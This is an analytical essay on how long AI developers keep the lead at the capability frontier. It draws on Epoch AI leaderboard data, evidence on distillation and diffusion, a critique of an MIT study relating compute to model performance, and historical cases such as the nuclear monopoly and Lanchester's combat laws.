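| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google DeepMind | November to December 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
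| OpenAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | June to September 2026 | 86 | Claude Fable 5 |

In this edition too, the top model changed 17 times up to June 2026, but the top developer changed only nine times. In the other eight cases, one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI had the top score on 1,020 of the 1,269 days, or 80%. Anthropic had it on 17% of days and Google DeepMind on 3%. The median spell with one developer on top lasted 85 days. OpenAI's spells had a median of 200 days, and those of the other two companies had a median of 40.

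A developer can hold the lead for a long time without being far ahead. On 5 February 2026, in the middle of OpenAI's 180-day spell in the lead, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The two models were 1.2 points apart, or about a month of progress. OpenAI stayed in front because it released a better model four weeks later and another seven weeks after that.

For someone considering a pause, a more useful measure is how long each record model stayed ahead of every rival's models, ignoring successors from its own developer. The median for the 18 record models is 91 days. GPT-4 is still first with 352 days, but o3 is now second. OpenAI replaced o3 after 55 days, but no competitor scored higher than o3 until Gemini 3 Pro, 216 days after o3 came out. Even the 216 days are not a catch-up time, because OpenAI kept releasing better models that competitors could learn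 from.

### When the margin is smaller than the error

Epoch AI counts any increase in the highest estimated score, however small, as a change at the top. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year at the top by scoring 0.3 points higher, although the 90% interval for each score is at least six points wide. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points. If the errors are independent, the chance that Claude Fable 5 is actually better is only about 60%.

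Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have already swapped places in the scores more than once. In June 2026, according to ProPakistani, Epoch AI announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In the data behind the July tenure count, GPT-5.5 Pro still led by 0.3 points. By September, Claude Fable 5 was ahead again. With the July scores, OpenAI's share of days in the lead rises from 80% to about 87%.

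The typical 12-week spell depends heavily on counting very small differences. If a challenger must beat the current leader by at least one point to take the lead, the margin Epoch AI uses when comparing American and Chinese models, OpenAI leads on 90% of days up to 1 September 2026, and the median developer spell rises from 85 days to 200. With a two-point margin, only Gemini 3 Pro interrupts OpenAI's lead, for 23 days. These rules favour whoever is already in front, so 90% is not a better estimate than 80%.

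Other choices matter less. Some of OpenAI's record models are expensive "Pro" versions, and comparing them with other companies' ordinary models may seem unfair. Leaving them out does not change any developer's spell, although GPT-5.2 would then have overtaken Gemini 3 Pro by only a quarter of a point. The September edition dates Gemini 2.5 Pro six days later than the July count did, so o1's tenure is 104 days instead of 98.

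The Arena ranking, in which users compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one, shows a similar pattern. *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), a note from the Japanese bank MUFG, reports that Claude 3 Opus first overtook GPT-4 on Arena in March 2024, within weeks of the date on the ECI. It also finds that the margin between first and tenth place is now often statistically insignificant.

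Epoch AI changed the ECI to a Bayesian model in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the new version has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. This should make it easier to separate real changes at the top from noise.

Which developer leads can also depend on the capability being measured. In mid-September, Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra first overall with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. But Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, with 167 points to Astra's 164. Anthropic had therefore lost the overall lead but kept its lead in software engineering, which is probably more relevant to automating AI research.

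### Why GPT-4 lasted so long

In May 2023 the strongest competing model with an ECI score was Google's PaLM 2, which was 11.5 points behind GPT-4. Progress was also slower then. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier of models without reasoning advanced by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. Closing an 11.5-point gap would take almost two years at the old rate and about ten months at the new one.

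OpenAI also did little to extend its lead in public. It released updated versions of GPT-4, but none scored higher than the original until April 2024, 13 months after the first release. Anthropic got to within about five points by August 2023 and closed the rest of the gap with Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI was still doing research and developing other models during this time, though from outside it looks a little as if the leader had halted.

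### How methods and capabilities spread

Diffusion can wear a lead down through publications, hiring, independent reconstruction, distillation and theft. Followers don't always need many details.

The academic team that came close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months knew that the system went directly from related protein sequences to a structure, and that it used attention and a component designed to handle rotations in space. According to Epoch AI, they did not know the exact architecture, the loss functions (the formulas that score errors during training) or the improvements to training. DeepMind published its full paper on 15 July 2021, the same day as theirs, so they could not have copied these details from it.

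Reasoning models spread even faster. Several, including DeepSeek-R1, followed OpenAI's o1 within months. Epoch AI suggests there may be a "four-minute mile" effect, in which one company's success convinces others that the goal is possible and worth a large effort. If so, even a leader that keeps its methods secret helps its rivals by announcing the result.

Epoch AI also reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not come out until February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the hearsay is true, most of that delay came from turning a working method into a finished model. Epoch AI points out that a follower who understood a new method immediately would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader would keep improving.

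It is harder to say how much staff moves contribute. Abiri (2025), in the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that trade secret law can stop employees from taking specific information to a competitor but not from using their general skill and experience there. He also cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China, but this doesn't show where they later took their knowledge. Epoch AI says that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that staff move in both directions between developers with more compute and those with less.

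Publication helps leaders as well as followers. Abiri reports that 66% of the foundation models released in 2023 were open-source, up from 44% the year before, and some of the most efficient open models come from followers such as DeepSeek.

### Distillation

Distillation clearly does more for the follower, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers in this way. (Strictly, distillation means training on the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next token, which customers normally cannot see.)

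Training a model on another model's outputs does not take much data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models on the outputs of R1. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 100 billion tokens or more, at least 25 times what DeepSeek used.

The smaller models that DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 show how much capability can pass from one model to another. AIME is a hard mathematics competition, MATH is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

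| Model | Active weights, billions | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much the model with 7 billion weights appears to have learned from R1 depends on the test. It is less than five points behind R1 on MATH but 24 points behind on AIME. Epoch AI found the same dependence when it estimated how much pre-training compute distillation saves. The saving was several-fold on GPQA but more than a hundredfold on MATH.

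Broader comparisons, though rough, suggest that distillation reduces the resources needed by a factor of several. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a factor of six. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer weights than the large ones they learn from. In head-to-head votes, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. On the ECI, though, GPT-5 mini is 4 points behind, or about three and a half months of progress at the frontier.

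Even so, Epoch AI expects distillation to narrow but not close a tenfold gap in compute. One reason is that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. Another is that strong reasoning usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error, so the follower still has to build tasks and run that training itself. Imitation alone also does not put a follower ahead, though it can bring the follower close enough for an original idea of its own to do so.

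### Theft and leaks

Someone who steals a model's weights gets its full capability at once, without training anything. Something similar happened in March 2023, when the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked online after Meta had shared them with researchers. Abiri describes how a family of derivative models followed. But LLaMA was far from the frontier. Its largest version scores 110 on the ECI, 16 points below GPT-4, so no developer lost the top position because of the leak.

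He also mentions a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed internal details of its AI development, and account thefts that affected hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users. The breach could have helped a competitor, although no public evidence shows that it did. The stolen accounts don't reveal how to train a model.

Stolen weights also become less useful for catching up if the leader keeps improving its models. A thief without the leader's methods and compute gets one model but not its successor. At the current pace, a stolen frontier model would fall 14 points behind in a year unless the thief could improve it.

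### What may make leads longer

The simplest way for a leader to keep its lead is to grow its compute faster than the follower does. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between America and China may be widening.

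In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but it was less sure about the longer run. Chinese developers can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and China may eventually make enough good chips of its own. Compute growth also helps a leader much less when its nearest rival is another American company that can buy the same chips.

A leader could also keep its best model for itself or a few selected customers, leaving competitors little or nothing to distil. But it would lose revenue that could pay for the next model. Former employees could still share what they know, and even a small group of customers would learn what the model can do.

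Third, the leader's models may speed up its own research. Epoch AI looked for signs of this in the public code of OpenAI's programming agent Codex. It reports that the share of working days on which contributors merged "very-high-effort" code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. This suggests that AI helps people write software, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI helps them find better training methods.

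AI assistance lengthens a lead only if the leader gets more of it than its competitors, by having the model earlier, running more copies or keeping a better version private.

### Do leads fade or compound?

Abiri disputes the "durable lead assumption", his term for the belief that a burst of extra speed in AI development leads to a lasting advantage. Some governments and companies argue that regulation would slow their country down in a race for AI, and he points out that this argument only makes sense if the assumption is true. If competitors catch up within months, he argues, a country that drops its safeguards has accepted permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

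Abiri considers three reasons a lead might last: competitors may be unable to afford data centres like the leader's, export controls may keep the best chips from them, and customers may find it costly to replace a model built into their other software. Against this, he cites falling costs and narrowing gaps. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell 280-fold in under two years. On Arena, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

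The MMLU figure exaggerates the change, because scores bunch together near the top of a test. But the gap also narrowed on the ECI, which corrects for this. What happened afterwards is less favourable to Abiri's argument:

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January 2024 | GPT-4 | Yi-34B | 9.2 |
| End of February 2025 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 |
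| End of December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.6 |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 |

Abiri's comparison ends a month after DeepSeek-R1 came out, when the gap was unusually small. By the end of 2025, the gap was almost as large as in January 2024. The table shows no steady trend.

Competitors soon match any particular capability, as Abiri says, but a country or company can keep the lead by producing new capabilities as quickly as others copy the old ones. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, even though Chinese developers have kept catching up with earlier ones. The value of such a lead depends on what a country can do with an advantage of several months. Abiri says this too, and he spends most of his article arguing that the security benefits are small.

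His point about efficiency has a similar limit. DeepSeek reportedly spent $6 million training a model that came close to one on which a competitor had spent about $100 million, although he acknowledges that the full development cost was probably much higher. Such efficiency gains make it cheaper to reach last year's frontier, but they weaken the leader's position only if the leader cannot use the same methods with its larger supply of chips.

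The opposite view is that leads compound. The leader earns more, learns more from its users and has better models to help with research, so it should pull further ahead. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, objects that OpenAI had this advantage in the summer of 2023. It had the best model and by far the most users, and he writes that its programmers should have been able to use what they learned to increase the lead, but that this "simply did not happen".

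This is good evidence against compounding through users and revenue alone, at least over a year or so. It is much weaker evidence about compounding through AI-assisted research, because GPT-4 could do little research by itself. DeLong's argument also doesn't explain why OpenAI regained the lead several times and held it on most days, which could reflect an advantage that persisted without growing.

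The disagreement depends on two rates. Suppose each point of lead lets the leader advance an extra *c* points a month, while diffusion gives the follower an extra *d* points a month, as in Gan's model. If *c* is smaller than *d*, the gap settles at a fixed size. If *c* is half of *d*, for example, the gap settles at twice the size it would have without compounding. If *c* is equal to or larger than *d*, the gap keeps growing as long as the leader's own research is also faster than the follower's.

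So AI could noticeably speed up research and lengthen leads without making any lead permanent. Nobody has measured *c*. The earlier worked example used a *d* of about 0.133 a month, based on an expert judgement about catch-up time. In that example, a 100-point lead would have to bring the leader at least 13 extra points a month before the gap could grow without limit.

Whether AI progress could sustain itself depends on how much further progress each advance makes possible through better AI assistance. Suppose each unit of progress makes another *f* units possible. If *f* is below 1, one unit from human research and new chips leads to 1 / (1 − *f*) units in total. With an *f* of 0.3, the total is 1.43 units, so AI assistance adds 43%, but progress still depends on people and chips. If *f* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit and progress sustains itself.

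Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet self-sustaining. In April, Epoch AI had described the gains as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. Even a modest difference in feedback could matter between close competitors. If the leader had an *f* of 0.3 and the follower 0.2, the leader would make 14% more progress from the same people and chips. The leader would still face competition, though, and the follower might offset its advantage in speed by copying.

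### Leads in other technologies

AI developers have competed at the frontier for only a few years, so older cases are worth examining. The best-known is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, 49 months later.

Forecasts of how long the American nuclear monopoly would last varied widely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might take up to twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, wrote in 1944 that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably by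 mid-1953. It repeated this estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test.

The agency's most probable date implied an eight-year monopoly, about twice as long as the real one. The Soviet Union had found more uranium, and its first device closely copied the American plutonium bomb, which spies had described in detail. Historians disagree about how much time the espionage saved. The case suggests that a leader can easily overestimate its lead if it bases the estimate on a follower's apparent lack of one resource and does not know how much the follower has learned in secret.

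When the American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, the United States had well over a hundred bombs, while the Soviet Union had only just tested its first. The Soviet Union was four years behind in testing a first bomb, but that lag is a poor measure of the difference in usable weapons.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists when different countries acquired several important military and space technologies. He wanted to know how likely it was that one AI project would be far ahead of all others at the decisive moment. The dates of the first tests and flights give these lags between the first and second country:

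| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Thermonuclear device | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | under 1 month |

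Some of these lags depend on what counts as the same achievement. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, but Alan Shepard, the first American in space, went up and came straight down. No American orbited the Earth until February 1962, ten months after Gagarin. The Soviet device of 1953 was less advanced than the American one. The Soviet Union first tested a comparable two-stage design in November 1955, which makes the lag three years instead of nine months. Benchmarks raise the same difficulty when a follower matches a leader on one test but not on others.

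These cases also exaggerate how quickly followers usually catch up. People remember them as races because two rich governments were trying hard to do the same thing. For many other important inventions, decades passed before anyone tried to copy them.

Business history offers larger samples. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon competitors learned about their work. Competitors usually knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about how the product or process worked within about a year of its development.

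A competitor that knows how a product works still needs time and money to make its own. In an earlier study of 48 innovations, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitation took on average about 70% as long as the original development and cost about 65% as much. At that rate, a product that took three years to develop would take about two years to imitate. Both learning how a product works and making it seem to be faster in frontier AI, since DeepSeek-R1 was finished four months after o1-preview was announced.

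*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry* (Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort, 2001) measures how long competitors took to enter the market for 46 major product innovations between 1887 and 1986. The average time from a product's commercial introduction to the arrival of competitors fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the gap of less than four months between ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and the release of Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. That is far below the average of 3.4 years, but Anthropic and others had been developing language models long before ChatGPT appeared. A developer that opened up a field where nobody else was working might keep its lead for much longer.

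## How far resources explain capability

Compute is the resource outsiders can measure best, so it offers the best test of whether a lead in resources leads to more capable models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), come closest to measuring this. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find out how much of the difference in the models' scores comes from training compute and how much from using compute well.

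The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The researchers adjusted the scores so that pure guessing counts as zero.

### The regression

Gaining ten percentage points is harder at 85% than at 50%, so the study converts each score y into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50% becomes 0 and a score of 85% becomes 1.7. The equation is

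ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model.

C is training compute, calculated as 6 × N × D, and β₀ is a constant. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That would raise a score from 50% to 69%, or from 85% to 93%.

The period term covers methods that spread through the whole field. If models from late 2024 score higher than models from early 2023 with the same compute, this term accounts for the difference. The developer term, or "secret sauce", measures how much better a company's models score, on average, than other models with the same compute from the same period. Ten companies have their own term, and the other developers fall into three groups by model size. The model term is the residual, which contains everything else.

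Developer effects are easier to understand as multiples of compute. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, measured against the group of small developers. To find the multiple M of compute that would give a small developer the same benefit, one solves

0.789 × log₁₀(M) = 1.407.

This gives log₁₀(M) = 1.78, so M is about 61. The logarithm of compute has base 10 although the log-odds use the natural logarithm, and someone who mixed up the two would get a multiple of 6. The same calculation works for the other developers:

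| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Standard error | Equivalent multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60.5 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

The study's largest gap in compute efficiency, 61-fold, is therefore between Nvidia and a group of small developers, many of whom only adapted a model that someone else had trained. This gap doesn't show that one frontier developer is 61 times as efficient as another. For OpenAI, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 550 times the efficiency of a small developer, even if one treats the 0.79 as exact. The intervals for Anthropic and xAI are similarly wide, too wide to rank these three companies.

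### What the study found

Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to divide the variation in scores among the regression's terms. This method adds the terms in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation, developer effects for 14% and shared progress for about 7%. The remaining 47% is unexplained. Among the 122 models from the ten named companies, compute's share rises to 45%.

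Shared progress made a given amount of compute 7.5 times as effective between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, a little below the central estimates of fourfold and fivefold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. But all of the gain occurred by the middle period, and the estimate for the last period is slightly lower than for the middle one. Progress in shared methods may have stalled for a while, or the estimates may be too noisy to show continued progress.

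Methods made the most difference in small models. The compute that the named companies needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, with company-specific and shared methods contributing about equally.

The study found that compute efficiency varied widely even within one company. With developer and period effects removed, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

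### What the 80 to 90% refers to

The study's main result is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short summary from the researchers' institute, attributes this share to "scale alone". The figure comes from splitting up the scores of two models, Llama 2 70B, the best of the first period with 30.2%, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last with 84.6%. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

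A share like this depends on the amount of compute at which the count starts. The published coefficients reproduce both shares if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is far too little to train a useful model. If it started at 10²¹ FLOP, the shares would be 62% and 84%.

The change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 doesn't depend on a starting point. Log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute grew about 5,000-fold, which by itself should have added 2.9. Shared methods added 0.7, and the difference between Meta's and OpenAI's developer effects added 0.3. The model term subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model and Llama 2 70B was efficient for a Meta model.

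This compares the best model of 2023 with the best of early 2025. Competitors on the same date differ far less in compute. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as many chips as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If their training runs differed by the same factor, OpenAI's advantage would be 0.14 in log-odds, whereas the 41-fold spread between models from the same company corresponds to 1.27.

If two developers are equally efficient on average and the model terms follow a bell curve, the one with 1.5 times the compute would have the higher-scoring model roughly 58% of the time. With ten times the compute, that rises to roughly 87%. Both probabilities may be too low, because companies choose carefully which models to scale up and release, so flagship models probably vary less than this estimate assumes. Even so, compute can explain most of the progress over two years but very little of the ranking among close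 competitors.

### Errors in the compute figures

The result for the frontier also depends on a training compute figure for GPT-4.5 that is almost certainly too high. OpenAI has not published the real figure. For GPT-4.5 and 15 other models with unpublished compute, the study used estimates from the website LifeArchitect, run by Alan D. Thompson (2026), who is not the study's co-author. He estimates the number of weights from prices, benchmark scores, available chips and other clues. He then makes a first estimate of the training tokens by multiplying the number of weights by a fixed ratio. If he kept to that ratio, doubling his estimate of the weights would quadruple his estimate of the compute.

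The study puts GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI has a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵, about a sixtieth as much. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Those chips would have performed between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ operations at 15% to 35% of their 16-bit speed. Even 100,000 H100s running for 165 days at their full 8-bit speed would have fallen short of the study's figure.

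Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are very uncertain, and they repeated the analysis without those 16 models. Compute still made the largest contribution, and the best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3. But the compute figure for this model is also doubtful. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion weights, of which only 37 billion are active for each token. *LLMs4All* (2025) gives the training data as 14.8 trillion tokens. The study's figure of 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP matches a calculation that uses all the weights. Using only the active weights gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one-eighteenth as much.

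DeepSeek's chip use confirms that the larger figure is wrong. The company used 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or about 2.7 million in total. Even at full 8-bit speed, its H800s could have performed only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, less than a third of the study's figure.

These corrections greatly reduce the part of the improvement since Llama 2 70B that compute can explain:

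| Later model | Training compute, FLOP | Basis | Compute's part of the rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 4 × 10²⁷ | study | 115% |
| GPT-4.5 | 5 × 10²⁶ | upper estimate from hardware | 87% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 × 10²⁵ | study, all weights | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | active weights only | 26% |

The table probably overstates the fall because it keeps the coefficient at 0.79. If the best models used less compute than the study assumes, the same scores would imply a steeper relationship between compute and performance. But the coefficient is only 0.47 among the named companies' 61 largest models. With that coefficient, compute explains 68% of the rise to GPT-4.5, even using the study's own compute figure. Settling this would require rerunning the regression with corrected data, but I don't think the present version supports a figure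 as precise as 80% to 90%.

Errors in the compute estimates can make compute look either less or more important than it is. Random errors weaken the measured relationship between compute and capability, so they understate the role of compute. But Thompson also uses jumps in benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro, to judge how large a model is. A model may then get a high compute estimate partly because it scores well, which makes compute look like a better predictor than it is.

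### Other reasons the split may be wrong

Distillation biases the results the other way. A distilled model scores well for little compute because the calculation leaves out the compute that went into the larger model it learned from. The study counts access to such "teacher models" as part of the secret sauce. This is reasonable for measuring what a company can do, but it can make capability that came from the teacher model look like efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models when it relates capability to compute.

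Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the study's example of progress in small models, shows how large this effect can be. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left on the larger model's outputs. The study's compute figure corresponds to about 100 billion tokens, enough for the retraining but not for training the original model. Nvidia and Microsoft had the highest measured efficiency, and Microsoft's small Phi models also learned partly from text that larger OpenAI models had written.

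Relying on MMLU-Pro probably exaggerates the importance of compute, because the test rewards broad knowledge and larger models can store more facts. GPT-4.5 is the best model in the sample, but Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with difficult mathematics problems, compute's share for the top models was 75% in the first period and 73% in the last. The spread in efficiency between models from the same company grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Some companies may have cared more about mathematics than others.

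The sample also predates most reasoning models, and the study excludes ten early ones. Including them lowers the estimated contribution of training compute to progress at the frontier, although compute remains the largest factor. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), reasoning methods can cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance by roughly ten times. Training compute therefore probably explained less in the period just after the study than its results suggest. But reasoning models use more compute to answer each question, so compute overall may have lost less importance than training compute did.

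Unreleased models are another source of bias. If weak developers publish only their successes, they look more efficient than they are, and the measured gap between them and strong developers is too small. When a large developer abandons an expensive model that scores badly, the sample loses a case in which compute didn't help, and the benefit of scaling looks more reliable than it was.

The regression also assumes that a better method multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds evidence that the gains depend on scale and have most benefited developers with more compute. If so, part of the advantage comes from compute and method together and cannot be cleanly divided between them. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the compute coefficient changed over time. The estimate rose from 0.64 in the first period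 to 0.80 in the last, but the standard error of the change was 0.19, so the check could easily have missed a real increase.

The study counts only the compute used to train each model, which is a more basic problem for measuring conversion. About nine tenths of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to other work, much of it experiments. A company can use those experiments to find a way to train its next model with less compute, and that model then appears very efficient in the regression. Epoch AI thinks this happened with GPT-5, which probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 to train but more to develop. Some of the "secret sauce" may therefore come from compute the study doesn't count, so the study could understate the value of a lead in total compute even if it overstates the value of a larger training run.

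### What a residual can contain

The same developer effect or model term can have many causes, so the first may not measure how well a company is run, and the second may not measure how well it handled one project.

Measurement error alone can make a poor result look excellent. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used compute about a quarter as efficiently as a typical OpenAI model. If its training compute was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and nothing else in the regression changes, it was twice as efficient as a typical model. With Epoch AI's estimate, it was almost 16 times as efficient. An outsider trying to explain the result would draw a different conclusion about OpenAI's management from each figure.

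Companies also have different aims. One that expects hundreds of millions of users may train a small model on far more text than would give the best score for the training compute, because a small model is cheaper to run. Thompson lists a recent model trained on 80,000 tokens per weight, compared with about 20 under a well-known 2022 rule for getting the most from training compute. In a regression on training compute, the extra tokens would look like waste, though they may save the company far more in serving customers than they cost in training.

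Luck matters most for single models. Researchers cannot try every combination of data and settings at full scale, and a choice that worked in small experiments may fail in the large run. Averaging over many models reduces the effect of luck, but the sample has few models from the frontier developers. The developer effect is a single average for the whole two and a half years, so if a company improved or got worse during that time, the change appears in the model terms.

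While only one company knows a method, the benefit counts towards that company's developer effect or model terms. Once competitors learn the method through gossip, hiring or reconstruction, the benefit counts as shared progress. A company that invents less but guards its methods well could therefore have a larger developer effect than a more inventive company that keeps few secrets.

The remaining explanation is skill, including good judgement about which experiments to run and an organisation that acts on the results. If a company repeatedly gets more from its compute than others do, on several benchmarks and with reliable compute figures, luck and measurement error become less likely explanations. But determining whether its people are unusually good, its methods are still secret or its managers make better decisions takes more than these numbers. It requires evidence of what the company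 knew, what it decided and what it did with its chips. Historians use this kind of evidence to explain why armies and firms did better or worse than their resources would suggest.

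## How military historians separate resources from organisation

To judge whether an army did better or worse than its resources allowed, a historian must first estimate what those resources should have achieved. The British engineer Lanchester offered a simple way to do this in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). He pointed out that a swordsman can fight only the man in front of him, but with guns a whole army can fire at the same few enemies.

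Suppose one army has *x* soldiers, each of whom puts *p* enemies out of action per hour, and the other has *y* soldiers who each put *q* out of action. Losses on each side then depend on how many enemies are shooting:

dx/dt = −q × y and dy/dt = −p × x.

Multiplying the first equation by p × x and the second by q × y makes the right-hand sides equal. It follows that p × x² − q × y² stays constant throughout the battle. The two armies are evenly matched when this difference is zero, so an army's fighting strength is

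effectiveness of each soldier × (number of soldiers)².

Under Lanchester's square law, 700 soldiers can match 1,000 only if each is about twice as effective, since (1,000 / 700)² ≈ 2.04. If all the soldiers are equally effective, the 1,000 wipe out the 700 and have 714 left.

### When the square law fails

The law applies when each side can aim at individual enemies. If both sides fire blindly into an area, having more soldiers also gives the enemy more targets, so strength depends on the number of soldiers instead of its square. The 700 then need to be only 1.43 times as effective. A historian who knew only that 700 soldiers had held off 1,000 could conclude that they were twice as good as their enemies or 43% better, depending on which law applied.

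Lanchester showed that the way an army fights can determine which law applies. In one of his examples, 100 machine-gunners, each with the firepower of 16 riflemen, face 1,200 riflemen. At long range, with both sides firing into an area, the machine-gunners have a strength of 1,600 to the riflemen's 1,200 and should win. At close range, the square law applies, and the machine-gunners have a strength of 16 × 100², or 160,000. Even if the riflemen lose half their men closing the distance, the remaining 600 have a strength of 600², or 360,000.

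Real battles rarely follow either law closely. O'Neil, in an essay quoted in Roads to the Great War (2018), says that very few land battles come close to following the square law, and that the version without the square fits a little better but still poorly. Lanchester expected air combat to follow his law more closely, since aircraft can attack from every direction. *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* finds that it doesn't, and that attackers and defenders do not benefit equally from numbers.

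Lanchester also left out training and morale. He thought an equation couldn't account for them, just as you can't judge the quality of wine by weighing it.

### Counting what a country can spare

Political scientists often measure national power by gross domestic product (GDP) or by an index that combines population, armed forces, military spending, energy use and steel production. Beckley (2018) argues in *The Power of Nations* that these gross measures mislead because they count a country's assets but not its liabilities. A large, poor population produces a lot in total but also consumes most of it.

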